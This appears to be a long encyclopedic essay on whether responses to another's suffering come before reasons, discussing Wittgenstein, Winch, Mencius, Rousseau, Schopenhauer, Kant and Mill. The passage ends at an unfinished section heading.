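# Moral necessity and the response to another's suffering

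## What does it mean to respond to suffering before having a reason?

Moral philosophers usually explain a good action by the person's reasons for it. On this view, someone who helps a stranger notices that the stranger needs help, takes that as a reason, and acts on it. A minority, most of them readers of Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), think this misdescribes what happens. They hold that a response to another's pain can be "prior to reasons," in that people help without basing their help on a reason, and that anyone who demands one has already misunderstood them. Their opponents reply that suffering is an excellent reason to help, perhaps the clearest one there is.

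A stranger collapses in the street and cries out. A passer-by kneels beside him, loosens his collar and shouts for someone to call an ambulance. Later a friend asks her why she did it, and she says, "He was hurt." Most people would find that answer complete, but it is unclear whether she is giving a reason for what she did or has no reason to offer and is simply pointing back at the man.

Philosophers have mostly argued about an older, similar case, the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller tends a wounded man whom a priest and a Levite have passed by. Peter Winch, a leading figure among Wittgenstein's followers at Swansea, wrote in 1987 that "nothing intervenes" between the Samaritan and the wounded man (recounted in Aldrin Salskov and Strammer, 2026, *Of Nuns, Saints and Samaritans*). It is hard to say what is missing between them. It could be a stretch of thinking, a justification,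 or something else.

### Reasons and causes

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. In the street example, the passer-by's reason to kneel is that the man is hurt and she is close enough to help. That fact favours kneeling whether or not she notices it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), normative reasons help to determine what a person ought to do, and they are what she should attend to if she deliberates. One such reason can outweigh another. If the passer-by were holding a toddler's hand at the kerb, the danger to the child would count against letting go.

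A motivating reason is the consideration on which a person in fact acts. If the passer-by's answer is sincere and accurate, her motivating reason is again that the man is hurt, so the fact that favours her action is also the one she acts on. The two kinds of reason can differ. Another passer-by might kneel because a crowd is watching and he wants to look kind. The injury still favours kneeling, but he does it for the sake of his reputation.

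An explanatory cause is whatever brought an action about, whether or not the agent had it in mind. The passer-by may have knelt partly because her parents comforted her when she was small, because she belongs to a species of social mammal, and perhaps because she had slept well, though she would mention none of this to her friend. Similarly, a bystander may hurry on because of a prejudice he does not know he has, which explains his hurrying but is not his reason for it.

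The differences are clearest when someone is mistaken. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she is unfaithful. Suppose the man in the street is an actor being filmed from across the road. He was not hurt, so no injury counted in favour of her kneeling. His supposed injury moved her to kneel, and the fact that she believed he was hurt explains why she did.

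Psychologism, the view that her reason was her belief even in the ordinary case, has become a minority position. One objection is that when she knelt, she was attending to the man and not to her own state of mind. Jonathan Dancy adds that people must be able to act for good reasons, and what makes kneeling a good thing to do is an injury, not somebody's mental state. Philosophers still disagree about how to describe the film-set case. Maria Alvarez holds that reasons for acting are always facts, which would leave the passer-by with only an apparent reason, while others let a false proposition count as her reason. On either view, "He was hurt" is about the man, not about her beliefs or desires. So a philosopher cannot show that she acted without a reason just by observing that she never consulted them.

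People do sometimes act with no motivating reason at all. In an example adapted from the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man turns on a radio out of a brute disposition to do so, and sees nothing good about having it on. He does not seem to be acting for a reason. The passer-by does not look much like him, because she can say exactly what was the matter. If her response is prior to reasons, it is not prior in the way a tic is, and anyone who defends the idea needs to explain the difference.

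### Compassion, empathy and the immediate response

Compassion is being moved by another's suffering in a way that includes concern to relieve it. Empathy is sharing or grasping what another feels, and it may or may not lead to concern. A bully, for example, grasps the victim's fear and enjoys it. Backström (2017) observes in *From nonsense to openness* that bullying would hold no thrill for someone who was not alive to that fear.

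Compassion does not require a successful rescue. Aldrin Salskov and Strammer imagine a Samaritan whose earlier attempts to help someone ended in that person's death. He is afraid to touch the wounded man, has no money, and sees nobody else on the road. He can think of nothing to do, turns away in despair, and grieves over the man from time to time for the rest of his life. They judge his love to be no less pure than that of the Samaritan in the parable, even though he lacks the means to help.

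An immediate response to another's suffering is one made without prior deliberation or inference. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe practical reason as the capacity to resolve, through reflection, the question of what one is to do. In an immediate response, that question never comes up. The passer-by still sees and hears, and she may draw on training. A nurse, for example, would probably kneel sooner and do more good. "Immediate" is therefore a broader term than Wittgenstein's "primitive reaction", which he used for unlearned, unreasoned behaviour on which later thought and language build.

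An immediate response may also depend on something that took years to acquire. *Compassion consolation and the sharing of attention* attributes a view like this to the French philosopher Simone Weil. She thought compassion was difficult because being able to attend to a sufferer at a given moment depends on being willing to accept a hard truth about the human condition, including one's own.

Someone who responds immediately can also think about *how* to help. Martin Gustafsson, one of Winch's critics, rewrote the parable with a Samaritan who hesitates because his family will worry if he is late again, the road is dangerous, and the wounded man looks unpleasant. When he finally helps, he curses his luck. Aldrin Salskov and Strammer contrast this Samaritan, who is thinking about whether to help, with one who wonders only how to get an unconscious man out of the blazing sun.

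### Three things that "prior to reasons" can mean

The most modest claim is that the response comes earlier in time than any reasoning. The passer-by was on her knees before she had considered anything. This is an empirical claim, and it may be true of some helpers and false of others. Even when true, it does not show that the helper acted for no reason. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a motivating reason as a premise in the practical reasoning, "if any", that leads to the action. The "if any" is important because a driver who brakes for a child has not argued herself into braking, yet the child in the road was surely why she braked. Philosophers use the term reasons-responsiveness for a pattern of acting that changes as the relevant considerations change, whether or not the agent deliberates. If the passer-by would have walked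 on after spotting the camera, then her kneeling was sensitive to whether the man was hurt, even though she never thought about it.

A much bolder claim is that the response needs no justification, which doesn't follow from the fact that she gave none. Backström argues that a response is unjustified only if someone could and should have justified it, just as a stone isn't blind merely because it cannot see. On his reading, Wittgenstein denies that ethical responses are the kind of thing that could and should be justified. Aldrin Salskov and Strammer argue that anyone who asks why the Samaritan helped is treating not helping as a possibility, which they regard as the beginning of temptation. They imagine him answering incredulously, "What do you mean, 'why helping'?"

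This seems too quick as a general rule about why-questions, since the friend may not have seen the man fall and may want to know what happened. There is also unease among Wittgensteinians. David Cockburn, in *In the beginning was the deed*, discusses Wittgenstein's remark that giving grounds comes to an end in acting, which is natural to quote in support of the bolder claim. He warns that the sense people find in the remark depends on a distorted conception of justification.

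Even if a response comes before any reason, it may still need justification. If the passer-by drops the toddler's hand at the kerb and runs to the stranger, her response is immediate, but the boy's father can fairly ask her to justify it. "I didn't think" would be an admission rather than a defence. Another pedestrian immediately recoils from the fallen man because he smells of drink. Winch (2021), in *Unity*, a paper he wrote in German for a 1987 conference, discusses this objection that primitive reactions can be immoral as well as moral. Since both responses are immediate, anyone who exempts compassion from justification has to say what besides speed separates it from the recoil.

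The last claim is that our concept of a suffering person depends on such responses. On this view, being moved by others' pain is part of forming a notion of it, rather than something added to a neutral notion formed first. In *Zettel*, Wittgenstein treats tending someone in pain as a primitive reaction and a prototype for a way of thinking. He wrote that language about pain is "merely an auxiliary to, and further extension of, this relation".

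Backström supports the claim with an argument about how children learn to speak. An adult can teach a child a word only if the child already hears that the adult is addressing it. A young child ignores two adults chatting in neutral voices but listens when they start to fight, though it has no idea what the fight is about. Nobody could teach the child this responsiveness with words, because the teaching would already rely on it. This is a good argument about learning, but it is less clear that it establishes a lasting dependence, since a person might need certain responses to acquire an idea and then keep the idea after losing the responses.

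The conceptual claim is also about human life in general, and does not imply that a particular person will respond on a particular occasion. The passer-by could have known exactly what she was seeing and still walked on. Winch nevertheless saw a link to the single case, and thought that Wittgenstein's phrase "an attitude towards a soul" helps explain the Samaritan's reaction. The phrase means treating someone as a living, feeling person, as opposed to holding the opinion that he is one. In *My Neighbour and My Neighbours*, a reply to Winch, D. Z. Phillips, another philosopher in Wittgenstein's tradition, asks exactly what that involves.

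Biology cannot settle whether a response to suffering needs justifying. Suppose researchers proved that human ancestors who answered cries of distress left more descendants. This would identify a cause of the passer-by's kneeling, and might help explain why she knelt so quickly, but it would not show whether her response needs justifying. Natural selection may also have produced the recoil from a sick stranger, and that origin would not excuse the recoil. Nor does an evolutionary origin discredit a response. People can spot an oncoming bus because their eyes evolved to see, and the bus is still a reason to jump out of the way.

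The conceptual claim is also unaffected, because it concerns what someone must be like to have the idea of a suffering person, not how such beings came to exist. In his review of *Wittgenstein on Rules and Nature*, Lars Hertzberg sets out a related puzzle. Wittgenstein said that philosophers should describe and leave causal explanation alone, yet his account of language learning appeals to primitive reactions. Keith Dromm, the book's author, argues that the conflict is only apparent. A better developmental theory could overturn these appeals if they were causal hypotheses, but it could not do so directly if they describe how people's concepts work. Backström makes the far stronger claim that science cannot explain ethics at all, since any scientific understanding of human life presupposes the openness between people in which he thinks ethics consists. The conceptual and causal questions can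 be separated without accepting that claim.

### What is in dispute

A passer-by who stops to help might tell a friend, "I couldn't just walk past." She is expressing moral necessity, the "I must" or "I cannot" of a person who finds only one course morally open to her, though she could physically do otherwise. Moral necessity differs from compulsion, such as a panic that leaves someone unable to move, and from a duty derived from a rule, such as a nurse's professional code. Strammer (2025), however, argues in *Goodness and necessity* that the pure of heart do good without perceiving it as necessary.

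One of three disputes raised by the case is whether the man's suffering is itself a reason to help him. If it is, "He was hurt" states the passer-by's reason for helping, and she may have acted on that reason without first reasoning about it. The answer depends largely on what makes a fact count in favour of an action. On desire-based accounts, a fact is a reason for someone only if acting on it would serve something she wants, which seems to leave a thoroughly callous pedestrian with no reason to stop. On value-based accounts, the good of relieving the pain is reason enough, whatever the pedestrian wants.

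Another dispute is over whether cruelty needs reasons in a way that care does not. Nobody would normally ask the passer-by to explain kneeling, but people would certainly demand an explanation from a man who kicked the stranger as he lay there. Backström says that people see even plain indifference as callousness, torpor or some kind of pathology. The asymmetry is hard to deny, but it has two possible explanations. Care may fall outside the practice of giving reasons altogether, or the reasons for it may be so obvious that nobody bothers to ask.

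It remains disputed whether an artificial agent, a computer system that perceives, chooses and acts, could respond to suffering in this way. A machine can respond without deliberating, as a fall detector does when it calls an ambulance, but nobody credits the detector with compassion. A machine might be able to act well towards the injured man if doing so is a matter of being sensitive to the fact that he is hurt. But if the concept of a suffering person develops from being moved by one, a system that had learned every human sentence about pain without ever being moved by anyone's pain might not understand those sentences.

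## Is compassion a natural feeling on which morality rests?

Long before Wittgenstein wrote about primitive reactions, philosophers held that compassion comes before reasoning, and some made it the foundation of morality. The oldest famous version of this view comes from Mencius (Mengzi in Chinese), a Confucian of the fourth century BCE who travelled between the courts of the warring Chinese states, trying to persuade their rulers to govern humanely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the book of his conversations was probably compiled by his disciples or their own disciples. Scholars cite it by book, part and chapter, so "2A6" means book two, first half, chapter six.

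### The child at the well

In 2A6 Mencius argues that everyone has a heart that cannot bear the suffering of others. He asks his listeners to imagine a person who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well, and claims that anyone would feel a shock of alarm and pity. He says this feeling would not come from wanting to get on good terms with the parents, wanting praise from friends and neighbours, or disliking the sound of the child's screams.

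Eno (2016), in *Mencius*, an annotated translation, stresses that the encounter has to be sudden, and that Mencius is describing how everyone would feel, not what they would do. The suddenness helps rule out the first two motives, since even a schemer needs a moment to work out what grateful parents might do for him. It does less to rule out the third, which Eno renders as dislike of the noise, because people can dislike a noise instantly. Some translators instead take the third motive to be fear of a bad reputation, which would make it a calculation like the others. On Eno's rendering, Mencius is denying that the alarm is merely the onlooker's own discomfort. The speed of the reaction can't establish that, but the child has not fallen yet and may not be making a sound, which supports Mencius's claim.

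Mencius concludes that someone who felt nothing on seeing a child about to fall into a well would not be human. He calls compassion the "sprout" of benevolence (Eno translates these terms as "seed" and "humanity") and says that people have four such sprouts, just as they have four limbs. Of the other three, shame grows into righteousness, deference into ritual propriety, and the sense of right and wrong into wisdom. A ruler who developed all four could protect the whole world, while a man who let them wither could not even look after his parents.

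Mencius's comparison with limbs suggests that he is describing what humans normally have. An unmoved onlooker would then be an exception, like a man born without an arm, who doesn't show that humans lack arms. On this reading, the claim is open to evidence, and modern experiments on spontaneous helping bear on it. If Mencius instead refused to count an unmoved onlooker as human, no example could refute him.

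Mencius excludes only ulterior motives, so the child's danger could still be the onlooker's reason, just as "He was hurt" could be the passer-by's.

### The king and the ox

A sprout must grow to become a virtue, and in 1A7 Mencius tries to help King Xuan of Qi develop his. The king asks whether he could be a ruler who protects his people, and Mencius answers with a story he heard from a courtier. The king saw a man leading an ox to slaughter, to consecrate a new bell with its blood. He ordered the man to spare it because he could not bear its terror, which was like that of an innocent man going to execution. He did not want to give up the ceremony, so he told the man to use a sheep.

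The king's subjects thought he was saving money. He denies it, but he can't explain why an innocent ox should matter more than an innocent sheep, and he laughs at himself. Mencius tells him there was no harm in it, because he had seen the ox but not the sheep. Mencius says that a good man who has seen an animal alive cannot watch it die, so he stays away from the kitchen.

Mencius then points out that the king would not believe a man who claimed he could lift half a ton but not a feather. Since the king's kindness reaches even an ox, he must be able to protect his own people but unwilling to do so. Mencius says he should "extend" the compassion he already has, as someone who cares for the old people in their own family can come to care for those in other families.

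The comparison with the feather is weaker than it looks, because Mencius assumes that pitying an animal is harder than pitying human beings. A king might well find it easier to pity one trembling ox in his courtyard than thousands of farmers he has never met. That this king spared the ox and had a sheep he had not seen killed in its place suggests that he did.

### How does compassion extend?

Scholars have argued for decades about what Mencius is asking the king to do. David Nivison thought he was offering an argument by analogy. Tanaka (2011), in *Inference in the Mengzi 1A*, sets out Nivison's version as a chain of inferences. The king is capable of compassion towards an ox, so he is capable of compassion towards his people. Therefore he is compassionate towards them, and so he will act compassionately.

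Manyul Im objected to each of the three steps. The first needs a general principle that anyone who can do a hard thing can do an easier one. The second moves from a judgement to an emotion, but a person can judge that he is able to feel pity without feeling any. The third moves from pity to action, but feeling pity doesn't entail acting on it.

Tanaka replies that an analogy only has to hold in normal cases, so the general principle is unnecessary. He adds that classical Chinese writers used one word, *xin*, for the heart that feels and the mind that thinks, so judging "this ox is afraid" could already express compassion. He admits that the last objection is the hardest, and answers it by reversing the inference, so that when the king acts compassionately, his act reveals the compassion that made it possible. This may well be true of a king who has acted, but King Xuan hasn't, and it is hard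 to see how the inference would lead him to act.

Other scholars, including Craig Ihara and Philip Ivanhoe, deny that extension is a kind of reasoning. A natural alternative is that it is training. *Ability and cultivation in Mencius 2A/6*, a post on a Chinese philosophy blog, describes a reading on which each person gradually cultivates the heart of compassion until it becomes full benevolence. The images of sprouts and growth suit this reading, and so does Mencius's story about a farmer who killed his seedlings by tugging at them to help them grow. But it makes Mencius's advice to the king rather odd, because the people are hungry now and Mencius tells the king that he is already able to protect them.

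David Wong thinks Mencius wants the king to use both reasoning and feeling, by recalling what he felt for the ox and reflecting on the likeness between the ox, an innocent man facing execution and the king's suffering people, until he begins to feel the same for the people. On Myeong-Seok Kim's similar reading, the king saw the ox as facing a death it did not deserve, and he should come to see his subjects as suffering hardships they do not deserve.

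In *Extending Kindness*, Waldemar Brys (2023) thinks both camps are wrong to assume that the king must extend an emotion. He points out that, according to Mencius, the king will be protecting his people if he extends his kindness, and no amount of feeling guarantees that. In 1A3, for example, King Hui of Liang moved grain and people between districts during famines and was proud of his efforts, but he did not open the granaries when people were starving in the road. Brys concludes that Mencian kindness is a capacity for acting kindly and intelligently, and that to extend it is to use it.

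In *The Epistemology of Mengzian Extension*, Brys adds that in 1A7 Mencius never objects to King Xuan's ambition to rule all of China, but tells him that protecting the people is the way to achieve it. This fits awkwardly with the example of the child at the well in 2A6, where Mencius carefully excludes ulterior motives. In *Action-Based Benevolence*, Brys accepts the consequence and argues that a Mencian ruler can be benevolent without any particular feelings, provided he is disposed to act benevolently. I think most readers of 2A6 would say this goes too far, since Mencius there calls compassion the sprout from which benevolence grows. Mencius may also have had a good tactical reason for appealing to ambition, as he was talking to an ambitious king.

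Wong's combination seems closest to the text. The argument starts from the king's compassion for the ox, but that feeling alone did not save the sheep, so something else has to direct it toward his people. *Analogical Reasoning*, another post on the same blog, makes this explicit by reconstructing the inference: the king ought to feel compassion for the ox because it has a certain feature, his people have that feature too, and so he ought to feel compassion for them. The first step already gives a reason for compassion, namely the feature the ox has.

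Mencius also knew that a natural response can spread too far. He criticises Bo Yi, an otherwise admirable recluse, for extending his disdain for wickedness so far that he would walk away from a villager whose hat was crooked. Nobody could tell from the strength of Bo Yi's disdain that he had extended it too far.

### Rousseau's pity and Schopenhauer's compassion

Jean-Jacques Rousseau worried about what civilisation had done to pity and, unlike Mencius, had no programme for cultivating it. In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), he imagines human beings before society and credits them with two basic drives, self-preservation and an innate repugnance at seeing a fellow creature suffer. He writes that this pity "comes before any kind of reflection" and that even animals sometimes show it.

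Rousseau argues that reasoning can suppress natural compassion. He describes a philosopher who hears someone being murdered under his window. The man has only to put his hands over his ears and argue with himself a little to stop his nature from identifying him with the victim. Uncivilised people, Rousseau says, cannot do this. When a fight breaks out in the street, the market women pull the fighters apart while the prudent man walks away.

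This describes well how someone can talk himself out of helping, but it hardly shows that pity would do well if philosophers left it alone. Rousseau mentions Alexander of Pherae, a Greek tyrant who stayed away from tragedies in case his subjects saw him weeping over Andromache and Priam, yet listened unmoved to the cries of the citizens killed every day on his orders. Rousseau tells the story to show how strong natural pity is, even in a brute. But it also shows that pity can be misdirected without any help from philosophy, since Alexander pitied characters in a play but not his own victims.

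Rousseau derives the social virtues from pity. He argues against the satirist Bernard Mandeville that generosity is compassion for the weak, clemency is compassion for the guilty, and humanity is compassion for the human race. But a judge who pitied every defendant would endanger their next victims. Rousseau accepts a similar point in *Emile* (1762), where he writes that pity turns into weakness unless people extend it to all mankind, and that they should yield to it only where it agrees with justice.

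In *On the Basis of Morality*, which he entered for a Danish prize in 1839 and published soon afterwards, Arthur Schopenhauer argued that only compassion (*Mitleid*) gives an action moral worth. *Mitleid, Metaphysics and Morality* (2019) explains that he examined what people actually do and which motives move them, and set aside what they ought to do. He thought that Immanuel Kant's unconditional "ought" made sense only within a theology, where there is a God to issue commands.

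Schopenhauer found three basic incentives, which Philosophy Now's *Schopenhauer's Compassionate Morality* lists as egoism, malice and compassion. Egoism aims at one's own well-being, malice at another's harm, and compassion at another's well-being. He argued that an action done for one's own benefit may be harmless but has no moral worth, and neither does an action done to hurt someone, which leaves only compassion. Compassion has a negative and a positive side, which he combined in the rule "injure no one; on the contrary, help everyone as much as you can".

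Schopenhauer's argument by elimination works only if his list of incentives is complete. Kant would have added respect for the moral law, which Schopenhauer leaves out because he thinks a law motivates nobody unless it is backed by reward or punishment. His proof therefore depends on his earlier attack on Kant, and anyone who has kept a burdensome promise to someone they dislike may doubt that the attack succeeds.

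Schopenhauer also tells a story that is more persuasive than the proof. Caius and Titus each plan to murder a rival in love, with no risk of discovery, but both give up the plan. Caius explains that he could not have willed his maxim as a universal law, or offers some other philosopher's principle. Titus says that when he came to make the arrangements, he had to think about his rival instead of his own passion, saw for the first time what was about to happen to the man, and felt sorry for him. Schopenhauer asks which of them is better and expects every honest reader to choose Titus. Many will, but the rival's life depended on whether Titus pictured what would happen to the man before carrying out the plan.

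### Kant's objection

This dependence on the moment had troubled Kant half a century earlier. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because cheating is bad for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but only out of self-interest, and few people would give him moral credit. Kant then makes the much more controversial claim that kind people can be in a similar position. Some people are so sympathetic by temperament that they enjoy making others happy, with no thought of vanity or gain. Kant calls their conduct amiable and says it deserves praise and encouragement, but he denies that it has genuine moral worth.

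Kant asks the reader to suppose that a philanthropist suffers a grief so heavy that it extinguishes all his sympathy for others. He still has the means to help them, and he drags himself out of his numbness to do so, without any inclination, simply because it is his duty. Kant says that only then does his action have true moral worth.

Part of the case against resting morality on compassion is that feelings come and go. A person who is grieving or exhausted may feel nothing for a stranger who needs help just as much as before. If the duty to help rested on sympathy, it would seem to lapse whenever the sympathy did, and someone born without sympathy would never have had the duty.

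Kant's deeper objection is that sympathy leads to the right act only by luck. He says in his preface that a morally good action must not only conform to the moral law but also be done for the law's sake, because otherwise the conformity will be accidental and unreliable. Sympathy moves people to help those in distress, which is usually right, but the rightness of helping plays no part in producing the act.

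In *On the Value of Acting From the Motive of Duty* (1981), Barbara Herman imagines a sympathetic person who sees someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of the Museum of Fine Arts. He feels an immediate inclination to help, and so he helps an art thief. Notes for a course at Pomona College compare him to Kant's shopkeeper, who would cheat if he could get away with it. The shopkeeper is interested in profit and the sympathetic man in helping, but neither is an interest in doing what is right, which Herman thinks a moral motive must include.

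### Replies to Kant

A defender of sympathy can point out that people acting from duty make mistakes too. A conscientious passer-by who mistook the thief for a museum porter would also help carry the crate. Herman's case therefore counts against sympathy only if the helper knows, or could easily guess, what is going on and keeps helping because the man looks tired. But most compassionate people would stop once they understood, some of them out of sympathy for the people being robbed. Schopenhauer's principle "injure no one" would also require them to stop.

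Kantians can answer that *properly informed* sympathy is no longer sympathy alone, since it also relies on a judgment about whose distress should count. This seems right, but it is a better objection to Schopenhauer than to Mencius, who did not rest morality on compassion alone. His other sprouts of virtue include shame and a sense of right and wrong, so an onlooker who had them would feel some shame about helping a burglar.

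Schopenhauer answered the complaint that feelings fluctuate. He admitted that people do not feel compassion on every occasion, and said they therefore need principles, which he compared to a reservoir that stores water for when the spring is not flowing. A man who has once felt what injury does to others can resolve never to injure anyone and keep to that resolution on days when he feels nothing. This would account fairly well for Kant's grieving philanthropist. It also means that on such days the man acts on a principle, so Schopenhauer has to say that the act still gets its worth from compassion he is not feeling.

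Kant himself can be read in a more conciliatory way. Richard Henson, whose proposals Herman discusses, argued that Kant may have had two different ideas of moral worth, only one of which requires that sympathy be absent. He added that even if an act has moral worth only when a person does it from duty alone, lacking sympathy need not be better overall. On this reading, Kant uses grief in the story to remove the philanthropist's pleasure in helping and make the motive of duty visible, not to recommend grief. While the philanthropist was cheerful, nobody could tell whether he would have helped without that pleasure.

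His later work supports this. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that people have a duty to cultivate their natural sympathetic feelings and use them as a means to active, rational benevolence. Mathias (1999), writing on Kant and moral education, quotes the most practical part of this passage, which says that people should seek out the places where the poor live and should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to escape painful feelings. Kant wants people to visit these places so that they will feel sympathy, whereas Mencius's good man keeps away from the kitchen to spare his feelings.

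Kant nonetheless gives sympathy a subordinate role. He thought it useless merely to wish a miserable man free of his misery. In the same late work he says that if someone catches a friend's pain and can do nothing for him, two people suffer instead of one, and there can be no duty to add to the suffering in the world. On this view, the despairing Samaritan of Aldrin Salskov and Strammer would gain nothing by grieving all his life for a man he could not help. But many people would think less of him if he had felt no grief. Kant explains why sympathy is useful to a person who wants to do his duty, but not why its absence would seem so terrible when it could not have helped.

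### From sprout to justification

Even if Mencius and Rousseau are right about where morality comes from, this would not show what makes an act of help right. People also naturally recoil from sick strangers, and Mencius himself saw that disdain could grow into something foolish. People therefore need another reason to cultivate the alarm they feel when they see a child about to fall into a well. Later evidence that compassion favours the near and the familiar makes this need more pressing, but the problem already appears in Mencius's story of King Xuan, who spared an ox he had seen and had a sheep he had not seen sacrificed instead.

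Kant's example of the philanthropist shows that a person can still help others after his sympathy has gone, but not that someone who had never felt sympathy could have learned what help is or why anyone should want it. Compassion may therefore be necessary for morality to develop, even if it isn't the standard for judging whether an action is good.

Even if an onlooker felt nothing when he saw a child about to fall into a well, which Mencius thinks is impossible, he should still catch the child. Because he feels nothing, his obligation can't come from his feelings.

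## Do we respond to suffering because we believe that it is there?

Mencius and Kant disagree about how much an onlooker's feelings matter, but neither asks how the onlooker knows that another person can suffer. Many philosophers since Descartes have thought that this needs explaining. An onlooker sees a body move and hears it make sounds, but he doesn't seem to see the pain itself. On this view, he must work out that the pain is there before he can care about it.

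### Mill's argument from analogy

John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this reasoning in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). He begins with his own case, in which first something happens to his body, then he has a feeling, and then he behaves in a certain way. If he burns his hand, for example, he feels pain and cries out.

With other people, Mill can observe only the burn and the cry. But burns and cries go together in others as regularly as they do in him, and he knows that in his own case the burn causes pain and the pain causes the cry. He concludes that something must connect them in other people too, either a feeling like his own or something quite different. Säätelä's *Human Beings and Automatons* quotes Mill's statement that he must believe other people "to be alive, or to be automatons". Mill chooses the first because it brings them under a law he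 already knows to be true of himself.

Mill was defending a belief, and he did not claim that people go through these steps before they help anyone. An account of helping needs one more step, from belief to action. The passer-by sees the man clutch his leg and cry out, infers that he has a pain like those she has felt, and kneels because she pities people in pain. On this account, her help depends on a belief that she has inferred from evidence.

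Mill's evidence is rather thin, since he has observed all three links in only one person, himself. Wittgenstein asked how anyone could generalise from a single case so irresponsibly. A defender of Mill can drop the analogy and say that pain is the best explanation of the crying, much as physicists explain tracks in a detector by particles they cannot see. Or he can say that people make the inference too quickly to notice. Either change might rescue the belief, but both accounts still put the belief before the response, whereas Wittgenstein thought the response came first.

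### Tending the part that hurts

In *Zettel*, a collection of cuttings from his manuscripts that his editors published after his death, Wittgenstein calls tending someone in pain a primitive reaction. In remarks 540 to 545, he argues against the suggestion that people tend a sufferer because they believe, by analogy with themselves, that he is in pain too. He says this puts the cart before the horse.

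In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers how children learn to talk about pain. A boy falls over and cries, adults comfort him, and in time they teach him to say "it hurts". Wittgenstein suggests that the words replace the crying and become a new kind of pain behaviour. Kronqvist (2023), in *Speaking Souls*, adds that other people are involved from the beginning. The boy sees his mother wince, hears her ask where it hurts, and responds to other people when he sees them in pain. Mill's observer, by contrast, gets the idea of pain from his private experience and only then wonders whether it applies to anyone else. Kronqvist objects that nobody starts life as a fully formed reasoner of this kind.

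Wittgenstein also notices that people attend to the pain behaviour of others in a way they do not attend to their own. A woman who burns her hand looks at it and takes no interest in her own grimace, but if her friend burns his hand, she looks at his face. She is therefore unlikely to have learned to tend others by watching herself. Beran's *Soul, not mind, out there in the world* quotes a related remark that when a man's hand hurts, one comforts the man, not the hand, and looks into his eyes.

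Mill could accept much of this, because how children learn to speak of pain is a separate question from whether adults have good evidence that others feel it. Wittgenstein's remarks threaten Mill's argument only if they also concern what it *means* to say that someone is in pain. Backström, Nykänen and colleagues (2019) read them this way in *Moral Foundations of Philosophy of Mind*. They think that analysing the concept of pain means trying to understand how people respond to others in pain and to their own pain. On this view, someone who had the sensation but none of these responses would lack the concept that Mill wants to extend to other people.

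Backström (2019), in *Philosophy of mind and/as the repression of interpersonal understanding*, rejects the idea that we infer another person's sadness from what we observe. Suppose an observer sees only water running from a woman's eyes. He might infer that she has been chopping onions or standing in the wind, but he has no reason to think of sadness, because he has not seen her *cry*. If he does see that she is crying, he already sees her sadness and has nothing left to infer. Backström thinks there is no inference to make, not even an unconscious and very fast one.

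This is too strong if it means that nobody ever infers a feeling. A man who comes home to find his wife's eyes red and a damp handkerchief on the table may well conclude that she has been crying. Backström allows for inference in special cases, but says these depend on ordinary ones in which people simply see that someone is sad. He also says he takes no position on any empirical hypothesis, so he can leave it to scientists to discover what the observer's brain does when this happens.

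### An attitude towards a soul

In part II, section iv of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein takes up Mill's word "believe". He imagines saying of someone, "I believe he is suffering," and asks whether he also believes that the man isn't an automaton. He says it would go against the grain to use "believe" for both. He then asks what information he would give somebody by telling them that a friend of his is not an automaton. Someone who met the friend in ordinary circumstances would learn nothing from it, except perhaps that he always behaves like a human being and never like a machine. Wittgenstein says that his attitude towards the friend is an attitude towards a soul, and that he is "not of the opinion that he has a soul".

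The passer-by on the film set wrongly believed that the actor was hurt. She could have doubted it, looked for blood or noticed the camera. But she never had to find out that he was somebody who *could* be hurt, and noticing the camera would not make her doubt that. She would probably be annoyed with him, as she would not be with a shop-window dummy.

Peter Winch developed this contrast in his 1980–81 presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, "Eine Einstellung zur Seele", named after Wittgenstein's phrase. According to Beran, Winch held that beliefs and attitudes have different kinds of object. People have beliefs about particular matters, such as whether a friend is profoundly unhappy. They do not, in the same sense, believe that she has a soul. They can form beliefs about her unhappiness only because they already relate to her as a soul. On this view, the passer-by did kneel because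 she believed that the man was hurt, but she did not derive that belief from a more general one about what sort of thing he was.

Winch also thought that nobody could describe this attitude apart from the reactions that express it and the human relationships to which those reactions belong. The passer-by did not adopt the attitude when she saw the man fall, and she could not drop it at will. Wittgenstein invites anyone who doubts this to try dropping it. A person alone in a room can imagine that other people are automatons, though he may find the idea uncanny. The test is to go out and tell himself that the children playing in the street are mere automatons and their liveliness is mere automatism. Wittgenstein predicts that the words will either become meaningless or produce an uncanny feeling.

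A sceptic can reply that a sentence may be pointless to utter and still be true. Nobody tells a colleague that he is not a penguin, but everyone believes it. On this account, "He is not an automaton" sounds like nonsense only because it is so obvious. Wittgenstein's best answer is in a manuscript remark that Säätelä discusses, where he says that an opinion can be wrong and asks what an error would look like here. We can easily describe being wrong about whether a colleague is a penguin, but it is much harder to describe being wrong about whether a friend is an automaton, at least outside a story about robots. Wittgenstein also imagines learning in a physiology class that human beings are automatons, and says that this would not change his attitude towards anyone.

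David Cerbone's chapter *All Souls* sets out two readings of how deep the attitude goes. On one, it is the background that gives opinions about other people their sense. The other brings Wittgenstein closer to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the policy of treating something as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. But a person can give up a policy when it stops being useful, which hardly fits the experiment with the children in the street.

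Norman Malcolm recalled a harder example from Wittgenstein's lectures. A tribe regards its slaves as automatons, although they have human bodies and speak their masters' language. When a slave is mortally injured and screams, the masters are no more horrified than if the ceiling had fallen on a printing press. Säätelä argues that the masters are not making an error, since they do not lack information. Following Cockburn, he thinks such people would be so alien that it is unclear whether anyone could describe their judgements.

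It is hard to be satisfied with this. Säätelä himself says that an attitude does not *make* anything alive, and that a fly would be alive whatever anyone's attitude to it. The slave's agony must likewise be real whatever the masters' attitude, so the masters have got something wrong. Actual slave owners were also not much like this tribe. They threatened slaves, lied to them and feared their revenge, and nobody does these things to a printing press. Beran says that callousness towards a suffering person is also an attitude towards a soul, and quite unlike ignoring a piece of wood on the ground. If so, someone can have this attitude without any kindness.

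### Knowing and acknowledging

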